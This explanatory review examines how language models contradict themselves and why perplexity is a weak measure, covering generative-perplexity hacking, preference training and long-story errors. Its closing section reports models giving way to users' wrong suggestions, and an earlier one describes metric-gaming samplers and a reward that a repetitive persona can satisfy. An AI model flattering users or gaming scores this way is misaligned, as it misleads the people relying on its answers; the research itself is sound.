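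### Why the results differ

The results vary mainly with what each comparison holds constant:

| Comparison | Held constant | Source of the conflict | Models correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "beak" with and without the canary costume | the word scored | context and world knowledge | 90–99% |
| target sentence after two stories | the sentence scored | context, often with world knowledge | 69–88% |
| "The laptop bought the teacher" and its reverse | all the words | world knowledge | 93–97% |
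| "patient" and "medication" | context and relatedness | world knowledge | 69–79% |
| "guest" and "medication" | context only | world knowledge | 17–43% |

Models do much better than chance when the competing influences are equal on both sides, but fail when relatedness favors the wrong answer. This suggests that they are sensitive to the conflict, but that other influences can outweigh that sensitivity. Takmaz and colleagues found the same pattern when the conflict came from the story alone. The entailment score that Merrill and colleagues tested also cancels out the effect of how common a sentence is, and it too contained a signal, although its sign was reversed.

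A model generating text has one context and many possible continuations, so general frequency and relatedness don't cancel out, just as in the tests that change the sentence. But the model isn't limited to two strange options. For the sentence about the cure, "doctor" is also possible, and the models nearly always gave it more probability than "medication". Ordinary conversation usually allows a continuation that is both typical and consistent, so the failures on "guest" and "medication" overstate how often a model would write something impossible.

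Impossible events also differ from contradictions. "The cure for the disease was discovered by the medication" conflicts with what readers know about medications but not with anything else in the text, and a fairy tale could make it acceptable. No story could make it true that someone has a cat and no pets at the same time. In an explicit contradiction, the context states the conflicting fact, so the model doesn't need to have learned it in training. The error rates in Michaelov and colleagues' study therefore don't apply to dialogue.

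Relatedness probably raises the probability of contradictions too. A contradiction is almost always on topic, so it has the same advantage over the off-topic replies in the 2020 experiments that "medication" has over "guest". It can also be a typical sentence, like "I love running", whereas the impossible sentences were odd in themselves. Both advantages matter less when the consistent reply is equally typical and on topic.

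Pairwise accuracy does not measure how much the probabilities differ. If a twelve-token sentence has a perplexity of 6.3 in a coherent story and 11.7 in an incoherent one, the conflict makes the sentence more than 1,600 times less probable. Pairwise accuracy counts this as one correct answer, just as it would count a difference of 1 percent.

High accuracy also doesn't guarantee consistent output. Suppose a model always gives the consistent sentence in a pair twice the probability of the contradictory one. Its accuracy is 100 percent, but if those were the only two things it could say, a third of its samples would be contradictions. When probability is split among many possible wordings, the rate can be higher or lower than any single pair suggests. To find out how often a model contradicts itself, researchers have to sample its text and check it.

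## Is perplexity a sound score for generated text and for choosing models?

Checking sampled text by hand is slow, so researchers often score the samples with a fixed language model and treat low perplexity as a sign of quality. They also use perplexity to choose between models, by measuring how well each one predicts the same held-out human text. Problems with the first use don't necessarily apply to the second, because a generator can produce whatever text scores well, but a model can't change the held-out text it is tested on.

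### Generative perplexity

Generative perplexity is the perplexity of one model's samples under another model. Researchers use it mainly for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. Calculating the exact probability that such a model gives to a text is impractical, so researchers score its samples instead.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, explain why this goes wrong. With G for the generator's distribution and R for the scoring model's, the average loss on a generated text is

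average loss = H(G) + KL(G ‖ R)

The training loss has the same form, but its entropy term is the entropy of human text, which no model can change. When perplexity is used to score generated text, the entropy is the generator's own, so the generator can lower its score by writing less varied text. Suppose the scoring model assigns a 70 percent probability to a person saying yes when asked if they have a pet. A generator that answers yes 70 percent of the time matches the scoring model exactly and gets a perplexity of 1.84, while one that always answers yes gets 1.43. A generator that produces only the scoring model's most probable text gets the best possible score, although human ratings fall when text becomes too probable.

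To show how easy the score is to exploit, Franca and Tong built four samplers with no trained parameters. One of them, Periodic, repeats a fixed list of tokens, so it produces the same text every time. The list makes no sense, but once it is in the scoring model's context, the model can easily predict the repeats. With a list of 400 tokens and a text of 1,024, the first pass could have a perplexity of about 2,000 and the whole text would still score about 20, if the model predicted every repeated token with certainty.

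The table shows results on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with GPT-2 Large as the scoring model. CoBit-M and Plaid are trained diffusion models. Overlap measures how much wording the samples share with each other, and MAUVE measures how closely a collection of samples resembles human text (both run from 0 to 1):

| Source | Generative perplexity | Entropy within a sample | Overlap between samples | MAUVE |
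|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 | 0.307 |
| Periodic, 400 tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| Ordinary left-to-right model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.047 | 0.925 |
| Mirror | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 |

Only one of the twelve trained models beat this version of Periodic. With other list lengths, its perplexity fell to between 4.73 and 7.14, far below that of human text. On LM1B, a collection of single sentences, Periodic's perplexity was 29.4, compared with 72.1 for the best trained model and 56.9 for human text.

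### Why the entropy check failed

Researchers already knew that loops such as those in Holtzman and colleagues' experiment get very low perplexity, so they usually report entropy as well. They count how often each token occurs in a sample and calculate the entropy of those frequencies. A text that repeats one word has an entropy of zero. But the calculation ignores the order of the tokens and any similarity between samples. A list of 400 different tokens therefore gets a higher entropy than human writing, even if every sample is identical.

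Comparing samples would expose Periodic but not Mirror, which draws 512 tokens at random and then repeats them. Mirror's samples differ from each other and use a normal range of words, yet it had a lower generative perplexity than seven of the twelve trained models.

Subtracting the generator's entropy from the loss would leave only the divergence, KL(G ‖ R), but nobody can estimate that entropy from a realistic number of samples. If 1,024 samples are all different, the simplest estimate is ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats, whether the generator can produce thousands of texts or billions. KL(G ‖ R) also barely penalizes a generator for leaving out most of what people write. Franca and Tong tried a cruder correction based on how much the token at each position varies between samples. It removed Periodic's advantage, but Mirror then scored better than every trained diffusion model.

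They recommend several measures rather than a single score. To judge individual texts, they have a strong language model choose the better of two samples. Three of the four AI judges they tested ranked all the naive samplers below all the trained models. The rankings of the judge they recommend agreed fairly well with those of nine people (a rank correlation of 0.67). A judge can't detect a generator that writes the same good text every time, so they also measure variety within and between samples. They then compare whole collections of generated and human text, using MAUVE and other measures that represent text in different ways. None of these measures is designed specifically to detect contradictions, so a good result on all of them would not show that a model is consistent.

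### Human stories are less predictable

Low perplexity can also be misleading when nobody is trying to exploit it. Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs Vision-Language Models*, compared stories that people and five AI models wrote about the same sequences of film images. Three of the models then scored the stories:

| Scoring model | Human stories | Model-written stories, averages by model |
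|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 13.58 | 3.12–4.31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.98 | 1.83–18.04 |
| InternVL3 | 11.44 | 2.41–5.93 |

The human stories' shorter length may explain part of their higher perplexity, but not all of it. They averaged 76 words, compared with 177 for the models' stories, and the opening of a text is usually the hardest part to predict. When both groups followed more detailed instructions, the averages were 165 and 203 words, and the human stories still had much higher perplexity (11.54 against 2.67 to 4.11 under Qwen3-VL).

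The human stories also scored higher on a combined measure of coherence, at 0.50 against 0.32 to 0.46 for the generated stories. Stories score higher on this measure when they keep returning to a few characters, connect events in varied ways and move between topics. It doesn't measure self-contradiction, so the result shows only that predictable stories were less coherent in a broader sense.

Post-training probably explains part of the difference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training makes a model's stories more predictable to base models from a different family. Perplexity is also a poor measure of quality among AI-written stories. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), AI judges preferred stories by reasoning models to those by comparable non-reasoning models, even though the reasoning models' stories had higher perplexity in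 all 60 pairs.

One possible repair is to correct for common words. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes a score called SLOR, which researchers have used to predict how natural people find a sentence:

SLOR = [log P(sentence) − log P(its words, taken separately)] / number of words

The second term depends only on how frequent each word is. Subtracting it helps judge whether a sentence is natural, but probably not whether it is consistent. In Li and colleagues' example about running, the odds in favor of "love" over "despise" were about 7 to 1 when the speaker liked running and 2 to 1 when they didn't. SLOR divides both odds by the same number, the ratio of the two words' frequencies, so it ranks both cases correctly only if "love" is between two and seven times as common as "despise". "Love" is surely far more common than that, so SLOR would score "I despise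 running" higher than "I love running" after both premises.

### A copying error that perplexity hides

When researchers compare models on fixed human text, a model can't improve its score by generating easier text. Periodic would assign human text zero probability, so its perplexity would be infinite. But a good average score can still hide a serious error.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) considers a simple task in which a model reads a string of zeros and ones and has to copy it. The paper proves that if the model copies some endless string correctly and confidently, however much of it the model reads, then for every large enough length there is another string that the model copies wrongly with almost no increase in perplexity.

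The theorem applies to transformers that generate text from left to right and encode each token's position in one of the usual ways. It assumes that the model always picks its most probable token and that no probability falls below a tiny positive minimum, which keeps the loss on any single token finite. The researchers calculate perplexity with the model's own output as the context.

The proof changes one bit of the long string. An earlier result shows that such a transformer gives nearly the same predictions for two inputs of equal length if they end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of positions. One bit is a tiny fraction of a very long string, so the model writes out the original string and gets the changed bit wrong. If the minimum probability is one in a million, that error adds at most 13.8 nats to the total log loss. Averaged over 1,000 bits that the model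 otherwise predicts with certainty, this is 0.014 nats per bit, for a perplexity of 1.014.

Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters and on a small transformer trained only to copy, using a string of 0s and the same string ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, the probability of correctly copying the final 1 collapsed, while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. The results for Gemma were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

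The earlier calculation about decisive tokens showed that perplexity would not reveal an error if a model made one. The theorem goes further because it guarantees that such an error exists. But it doesn't specify how long the string must be, and it guarantees only one bad string at each length. It does not show that perplexity averaged over a large test set would be lower for the worse of two models.

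### Confidence and accuracy

Perplexity can pick the less accurate model even when nothing dilutes the errors. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions, always giving its chosen answer the same probability c. If it is right in a fraction a of cases, then

log-perplexity = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

Compare two such models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
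| Accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Loss from right answers | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Loss from wrong answers | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Log-perplexity | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Perplexity selects model A, although model B is right more often. At a confidence of 0.99, model B would need an accuracy above 89.3 percent to be selected. Perplexity can also reject a more accurate model because its confidence is too low. A model with 90 percent accuracy and a confidence of 0.6 has a log-perplexity of 0.55, which is worse than the 0.54 of a model with 77 percent accuracy and a confidence of 0.8.

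Model B is the better choice if the developer wants a single answer, but model A is better if the developer wants at least one right answer among several samples. Ten samples from model A include the right answer about 98 percent of the time, compared with about 86 percent for model B.

Overconfidence is also easy to correct in this simple case. Raising model B's temperature to about 2.65 lowers its confidence to 0.85 without changing how it ranks the answers. Its log-perplexity falls to 0.42, and choosing by perplexity then gives the more accurate model. Adjusting each model's temperature on separate data before comparing them would remove some of these errors, though real models are not equally overconfident about everything.

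To see how often the problem arises in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones, saving a copy every 100 training steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so lower perplexity was a very good guide to accuracy. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, meaning that copies with worse perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities because it was also among the most confident.

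### Good words in a bad order

An older experiment suggests that perplexity is also a poor guide to how a document fits together. In *Model Criticism for Long-Form Text Generation*, Deng, Kuleshov and Rush (2022) invented a language in which each text follows a chain of 50 hidden states, and each state produces between 4 and 11 words. They trained a transformer on it, sampled new texts, inferred each text's hidden states, and measured how probable those chains were under the language's true rules. They call the result latent perplexity.

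The transformer's ordinary perplexity was 2.28, close to the 1.99 of the true process. Its latent perplexity was 64.80, compared with 44.30 for real data. This second difference is smaller than it looks. It is 0.38 nats per state, or about 0.05 nats per word when spread over seven or eight words, which would raise a perplexity of 1.99 only to 2.09.

Deng and colleagues then applied the method to real articles, using each section's type as the hidden state. A typical failure was a generated article with two "background" sections. On Wikipedia articles without section titles, going from the smallest to the largest GPT-2 improved ordinary perplexity from 15.84 to 11.99, but latent perplexity rose slightly from 5.47 to 5.56, compared with 4.80 for real articles. For medical papers, GPT-Neo had slightly lower perplexity than GPT-2 (11.09 against 11.50), but annotators scored its section order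 at 0.50, compared with 0.71 for GPT-2 and 0.87 for real papers.

These models are small and old, and a repeated section is not a contradiction. The experiment still shows that ordinary perplexity can improve a lot without any improvement in a property that depends on distant parts of a text.

### Scoring only the tokens that need distant text

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, propose keeping perplexity but averaging over only some of the tokens. Their score, LongPPL, uses a strong reference model to predict each token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts if the full text raises its log-probability by more than 2 nats (a factor of about 7.4 in probability) and its probability given the full text is above 13.5 percent. The second condition removes tokens that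 are hard to predict even with the full text. LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the tokens that meet both conditions.

Few tokens qualify. In 10,000 government reports of about 32,000 tokens each, *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) found that they made up 1.42 percent of the total. Restricting the score to such tokens nevertheless made a large difference to how well it predicted Fang and colleagues' results on three tests of long-context ability. A perfect score would have a correlation of −1 with performance, since lower perplexity should mean better results:

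| Score | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

More recent work supports this. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data, varying only design details. The models' scores on a long-context benchmark ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, and loss at the end of long-context training explained only 6 percent of the variation. LongPPL closely tracked scores on that benchmark and a second one. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) found that, on an arithmetic task with inputs of 16,384 tokens, a method for extending Llama 2's context cut perplexity from over 100 to 15.38. But perplexity on the answers alone was about 16, worse than the 10 expected from guessing digits at random.

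LongPPL therefore corrects much of the problem caused by averaging, but only for long-range dependence. It ignores tokens that the nearby text already makes predictable, so it would not detect a chatbot's failure to account for text it generated three sentences earlier. On short reasoning chains, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found that two versions of LongPPL correlated with the outcome of interest at only 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

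LongPPL also depends on its reference model. If that model fails to predict the consistent word from the full text, LongPPL leaves the word out, so it can't reveal a weakness that the evaluated model shares with the reference model. Many of the tokens it includes may be names or figures from earlier in the document, which a model can retrieve without detecting a contradiction. Selecting tokens also doesn't correct for overconfidence, which Veličković and colleagues regard as a fault of perplexity itself.

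### When perplexity is a reasonable choice

Perplexity on held-out human text needs no labels, judges or generated samples, and every token of ordinary text tests the model. On average, no model can score better than the true distribution of the text, so a model can't improve its expected score by becoming repetitive or assigning baseless probabilities. This protection is incomplete, because a mixture that is mostly noise can still score well.

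Perplexity also tracks many abilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that lower perplexity on short texts consistently predicts better performance on short tasks, but much less so on long ones. Perplexity also tends to change smoothly within a single training run. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tested the Hunyuan-A13B base model on Chinese text, English text and code, and found that perplexity fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training tokens.

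Perplexity is best justified for comparing versions of one model during training, or different models with the same vocabulary, on text similar to what they will handle. The models should also be about equally well calibrated, and the developer should care more about prediction in general than about one rare kind of error. That last condition often doesn't hold when the goal is consistency, because a few rare tokens can decide whether a text contradicts itself. Mistakes on those tokens barely change perplexity, and slightly better predictions of spelling could easily cancel the difference. A developer who wants the more consistent of two models has to compare their predictions on those tokens or count the contradictions in the text they generate.

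## Does training against contradictions remove them?

Developers can use labelled contradictions both to test a model and to train it not to produce such text. Li and colleagues used them to retrain the dialogue model that had given high probability to contradictions.

### The unlikelihood loss

Consistent replies keep the usual likelihood loss. For a contradictory reply y⁻ in a context x, unlikelihood training adds a penalty on every token:

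unlikelihood loss = − Σₜ log [1 − q(y⁻ₜ | x, y⁻₁ … y⁻ₜ₋₁)]

total loss = likelihood loss on consistent replies + α × unlikelihood loss on contradictory replies

A token with probability 0.01 adds 0.01 nats to the penalty, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.9 adds 2.30. The weight α scales the penalty.

The gradient of the penalty shows where the probability taken from these tokens goes. The model turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^z for a token with score z by the sum of e^z over all tokens. Let p be the probability of the penalized token and pⱼ that of another token j. Raising the penalized token's score increases p at a rate of p(1 − p), and raising the score of j decreases p at a rate of p × pⱼ. The loss −log(1 − p) rises by 1/(1 − p) per unit of p. Multiplying these rates gives

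gradient on the penalized token's score = p

gradient on the score of token j = −p × pⱼ / (1 − p)

Training moves each score against its gradient. The penalized token's score falls by an amount proportional to p, and the other scores together rise by the same amount, with the largest increases for tokens that were already likely.

Suppose that a speaker has just said they do not like running, and that the model has to continue "I … running". With invented probabilities and one large training step, penalizing "love" has this effect:

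| Next word | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| love (penalized) | 60% | −0.60 | 36.2% |
| like | 30% | +0.45 | 51.7% |
| hate | 8% | +0.12 | 9.9% |
| despise | 2% | +0.03 | 2.3% |

About nine tenths of the freed probability goes to "like", which contradicts the speaker just as much. The penalty marks "love" as wrong here without indicating which word would have been right. To make the model consistent, training must also penalize the other contradictory wordings or raise the probability of consistent ones through the likelihood term.

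### Results on the dialogue model

Li and colleagues trained on 110,000 contradicting pairs from Dialogue NLI, with the entailing and neutral pairs as positive examples. The table gives the average perplexity of each kind of reply before and after:

| Reply | One-sentence context, before | After | Full dialogue, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailing | 8.54 | 9.1 | not tested | not tested |
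| Triple-entailing | 17.5 | 26.6 | 23.3 | 21.5 |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 40.3 |
| Contradicting | 12.5 | 248.9 | 35.9 | 63.5 |

After training against contradictions, the model given a one-sentence context preferred neutral replies over contradictory ones in 78 percent of comparisons, up from 18 percent. It preferred triple-entailing replies over contradictory ones in 85 percent, up from 41 percent. General prediction worsened only slightly, with perplexity on ConvAI2 rising from 11.4 to 11.9.

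The gain was smaller on full dialogues, where accuracy rose from 36.8 to 69.8 percent against neutral replies and from 66.5 to 89 percent against triple-entailing ones. The log-probability of contradictions fell by about 3.0 nats per token in the one-sentence test but by only 0.57 in the full dialogues. The full dialogues are closer to how people use a chatbot, and the model still ranked the contradiction above a neutral reply in about 30 percent of them.

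The training did more than suppress common phrases. In the example about running, "I love running" had a perplexity of 226.9 when the speaker disliked running and 3.1 when they liked it, a difference of 4.3 nats per token, up from almost none before training. "I despise running" changed by 3.3 nats per token in the other direction. A model that had only learned to avoid the word "love" would have failed on one of the two premises. This is only one example, but the higher accuracy across the test set supports the same conclusion.

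### What the test could not show

The training and test pairs came from the same dataset, and the same rules produced their labels. To do well on contradictions made by changing a number, a model only has to learn to avoid numbers that differ from those in the context. Avoiding them would help with "a brother and four sisters", but not with a contradiction that takes some inference to notice, such as a vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger. Li and colleagues did not test the model on contradictions from another source.

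Penalizing every token also directs much of the penalty at tokens that don't cause the contradiction. For example, a contradiction might copy the premise but change "12 years" to "fifteen years". If the copied tokens each have a probability of 0.9 and "fifteen" has 0.05, the penalty pushes each copied token's score down by 0.9 and that of "fifteen" by only 0.05. The copied tokens are harmless and also appear in consistent replies.

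The likelihood term pushes them back up, and a simple case shows where the two forces balance. Suppose a token comes next in every consistent reply and every contradictory reply to some context, with equally many of each. Training then minimizes −log p − α log(1 − p), which is lowest when

p = 1 / (1 + α)

When α is 1, the model gives this token a probability of 0.5, although the token is certain to come next. A similar effect may explain why the perplexity of triple-entailing replies rose from 17.5 to 26.6 in the one-sentence test. Perplexity did not rise on full dialogues, so the damage was not general.

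Li and colleagues also asked people to compare chatbots, but only those trained against repetition or the overuse of common words, so nobody rated how often the model trained against contradictions still contradicted itself in conversation. To reduce repetition, the researchers had penalized text that the model generated itself. The contradictions they penalized came from a dataset instead, and the model might rarely have produced those sentences anyway.

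### Preference training and lost probability

Training only on good replies can teach a model to give them to the wrong prompts. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, tracked models of up to 2.8 billion parameters as they learned preferred responses to 5,000 prompts. The models also became steadily more likely to answer one prompt with the response to another. The equivalent in a dialogue model would be giving one persona the facts of another, which is a reason to include examples of what not to say.

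Developers now usually do this with preference training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method, learns from pairs of a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻:

loss = −log σ(β [log q(y⁺)/q₀(y⁺) − log q(y⁻)/q₀(y⁻)])

Here q₀ is the model before this stage, β is a scale, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The notation omits the prompt. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. If the preferred response's log-probability falls from −10 to −15 and the rejected one's falls from −12 to −25, the gap grows from 2 to 10 and the loss falls, although both responses have become less probable.

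Some related methods are closer to unlikelihood training. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) show that one of them, ASFT, amounts to the likelihood loss on the preferred response plus −log(1 − q) on the rejected one, with q adjusted for length. They tuned a range of such methods equally carefully and found none that clearly beat DPO. Results depended most on whether a loss compared the two responses or scored each separately, as unlikelihood does. They tested instruction following and mathematics, but not consistency.

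DPO penalizes a rejected token differently from unlikelihood. Apart from a factor that shrinks as the pair becomes well separated, it pushes the rejected token's score down by 1 − p and every other score up by pⱼ. Multiplying both by p/(1 − p) gives the unlikelihood gradient. Unlikelihood therefore almost ignores a token that is already improbable, while DPO pushes it down hard. The next table shows one large step against a token with a probability of 0.1 percent, again with invented numbers:

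| Token | Before | After a DPO-style push on D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95.4% |
| B | 9% | 4.2% |
| C | 0.9% | 0.39% |
| D (rejected) | 0.1% | 0.016% |

D had almost no probability to lose, yet A gained more than 5 percentage points, nearly all of them from B. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. An unlikelihood step of the same size would barely change the probability of any of the four tokens. If B is a good continuation and A is a cliché, the model gets worse at something unrelated to the training pair. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also attributes the drop in probability to these negative updates, and proposes a training method that penalizes sharp curvature in the loss.

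When the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same words, however, the pushes on all the other tokens cancel. This leaves one push up on the preferred token and one down on the rejected token, so the preferred token should become more probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that it often becomes less probable. They trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

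The explanation is that a model cannot adjust its scores independently. Each score is the product of a vector for the token and a vector for the context, and a training step moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose for simplicity that each vector is a single number for agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the context by −1 − (−1.5), or +0.5:

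| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −1 | −0.50 | 85% | 80% |
| Never (rejected) | −1.5 | −0.75 | 10% | 7% |
| Yes | +1 | +0.50 | 5% | 13% |

"No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has become more likely relative to both. "Never" is a more emphatic refusal than "No", so moving the model from "Never" towards "No" also moves it towards "Yes".

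The same thing happened with full responses. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses the model had generated. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After training, the refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs whose two responses had the least similar internal states in the model raised the refusal rate instead. Adding a likelihood term for the preferred response also raised it, but by less.

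Developers should pair a consistent reply with a contradictory one, not with another consistent reply that is slightly worse. They should also check the probability of the consistent reply, because it can fall even while the gap between the two replies grows. It is less clear whether pairs that differ by one word are risky. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, similarity between the model's internal states predicted which pairs caused this fall, but the number of shared words did not.

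When a preferred answer loses probability, the loss is often harmless, since the probability can go to other wordings of the same answer. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the effects of DPO's positive and negative parts, and suggests that the negative part helps DPO generalize better than training on good responses alone.

### Rewarding consistency in conversation

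Reinforcement learning avoids one weakness of Li and colleagues' method because it scores the text the model generates. It can penalize a contradiction in any wording, provided that something detects it. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes an early version by Shea and Yu from 2023, which rewarded staying in character and penalized contradictions of the profile or earlier statements. That version lacked this advantage because it trained on a fixed set of conversations instead of newly generated text.

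Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained on new conversations. Their models played a person making conversation, a student with a preferred way of learning, or a patient in therapy, while a second model played the other speaker. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judged whether each line fitted the persona, whether it conflicted with any of the speaker's earlier lines, and whether questions about the persona would still get the same answers from the dialogue so far.

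Before any extra training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored as follows, where 1 means that the judge found no inconsistency:

| Role | Fits the persona | Consistent with earlier lines |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation partner | 0.619 | 0.992 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.800 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.681 |

In open conversation, the model almost never contradicted its own earlier lines. It mainly failed by departing from its assigned persona. The low score for patients probably partly reflects false alarms, because a line passes only if the judge finds it consistent with every earlier one. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 percent of consistent pairs, a line that follows 30 others would fail 26 percent of the time.

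Abdulhai and colleagues then trained this model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, rewarding it for fitting the persona. The score for fit rose by 58.5 percent for the conversation partner, 20.6 percent for the student and 37.6 percent for the patient. PPO also did better than both likelihood training on the conversations and a preference method that learned from fixed examples. If the conversation partner's score started at the 0.619 in the table, it ended at about 0.98.

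These are large gains, but the main measure of success was the same score that the training had rewarded. People checked only ten dialogues from the trained models. A line can also fit the persona without being interesting, so a patient who keeps repeating that they feel anxious would get full marks. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalize legitimate change, such as a patient's slow improvement.

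Post-training can also cause inconsistency, so a contradiction in a finished assistant may not come from the imitated text or the likelihood loss. Preference training teaches models to be helpful and cheerful, so a model playing one of their simulated depressed patients may seem cured after a few turns.

### Contradictions in long stories

Long stories test consistency without a partner who might lead the model astray. For *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), models wrote stories from 2,000 prompts that asked for 8,000 to 10,000 words. A checker based on OpenAI's o4-mini extracted suspicious passages, compared them in pairs and had to quote both sides of every conflict. Some of the results were:

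| Model | Average words per story | Errors per 10,000 words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.113 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.305 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.520 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.537 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.711 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 3.447 | 0.38 |

GPT-5 made one detected error in about 6,000 sentences, assuming 15 words per sentence. The errors counted include shifts of style, abandoned plot lines and anachronisms, such as an iPhone in Victorian London, as well as contradictions.

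However, the checker found only 55 percent of the 1,000 inconsistencies that Li, Guo and colleagues planted in 200 stories. Of the passages it flagged, 88 percent were real errors. If natural errors are as hard to find as planted ones, the true rates are about 1.6 times those in the table, or one error in roughly 3,700 sentences for GPT-5. Two professional web novelists found only 17 percent of the planted errors, so most readers would notice fewer than the checker did.

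The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to the length of the story. If every pair of sentences had the same chance of conflicting, doubling the length would roughly quadruple the errors. The models apparently do better than that, perhaps because most new sentences concern only a few of the earlier facts. Distance still matters for some facts. Contradictions about geography came on average 31 percent of the story's length after the original statement, or about 2,800 words in a story by GPT-5.

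In two Qwen models, the passages with errors also had 12 and 19 percent higher entropy than the stories as a whole, meaning that the models were less certain of the next token there. Li, Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have some information about their own errors. But names, dates and numbers, where contradictions occur, are hard to predict even when they are correct. Comparing the entropy of errors with that of correct details of the same kind would be more convincing.

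In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 20 of these prompts. GPT-5.4-nano had no detected errors in its 20 shortest stories, which total about 83,000 words. That sample is too small to rule out a rate of 0.36 detected errors per 10,000 words, so it does not show that the model has a lower error rate than GPT-5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a rate of 1.07 at the same target length, so contradictions have not disappeared from all newer models.

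ConWriter reduces contradictions without training. It writes a story scene by scene and keeps a record of fixed facts and the current state of the story. Before each scene, it lists what must already be true, what must change and what must not. It then checks the draft against the list and rewrites only the sentences that break it. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this cut the error rate from 1.07 to 0.13, or from about ten detected errors to one. For Qwen3.5-Plus, the rate fell from 0.17 to 0.04, but each figure appears to represent a single error, the second in a much longer story. The benefit is therefore clear only for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had many errors to begin with.

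Mathematics gives stronger evidence that likelihood pre-training does not prevent a complete system from reasoning coherently. Models of late 2026 can write long proofs, in which one contradictory step can invalidate the result. But these systems are also trained with reinforcement learning on checkable problems, reason at length before answering and often make many attempts, so their proofs don't show that likelihood training alone would be enough.

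### Giving way to the user

In conversation, a model can contradict itself by agreeing with a user whose suggestion conflicts with its earlier answer. *MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark of 273 conversations, includes 50 that test for this. In one, the model explains how to set up an e-reader and says that registration comes after connecting to Wi-Fi. The user later asks whether choosing a book is the only step left now that the Wi-Fi works. Most of the leading models at the time said yes, leaving out registration.

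Overall scores on the benchmark have risen quickly. In Scale Labs' *multichallenge update*, Gemini 3 Pro led with 65.67 out of 100, but the update describes self-coherence, the category with the e-reader example, as still "stubbornly difficult". A more recent Scale Labs leaderboard puts GPT-6.1 Sol at 81.95. It gives only overall scores, so the improvement may have come mostly from the other three categories.

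Models show the same weakness on clinical questions. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models such questions and presented the possible answers over several turns instead of all at once. Accuracy and resistance to wrong suggestions fell by up to 30 percent on average, and by 65 percent in some models. Models that had at first declined to answer accepted wrong suggestions about as often as right ones, in up to half of cases, so they were not changing their response only when the new answer was better.

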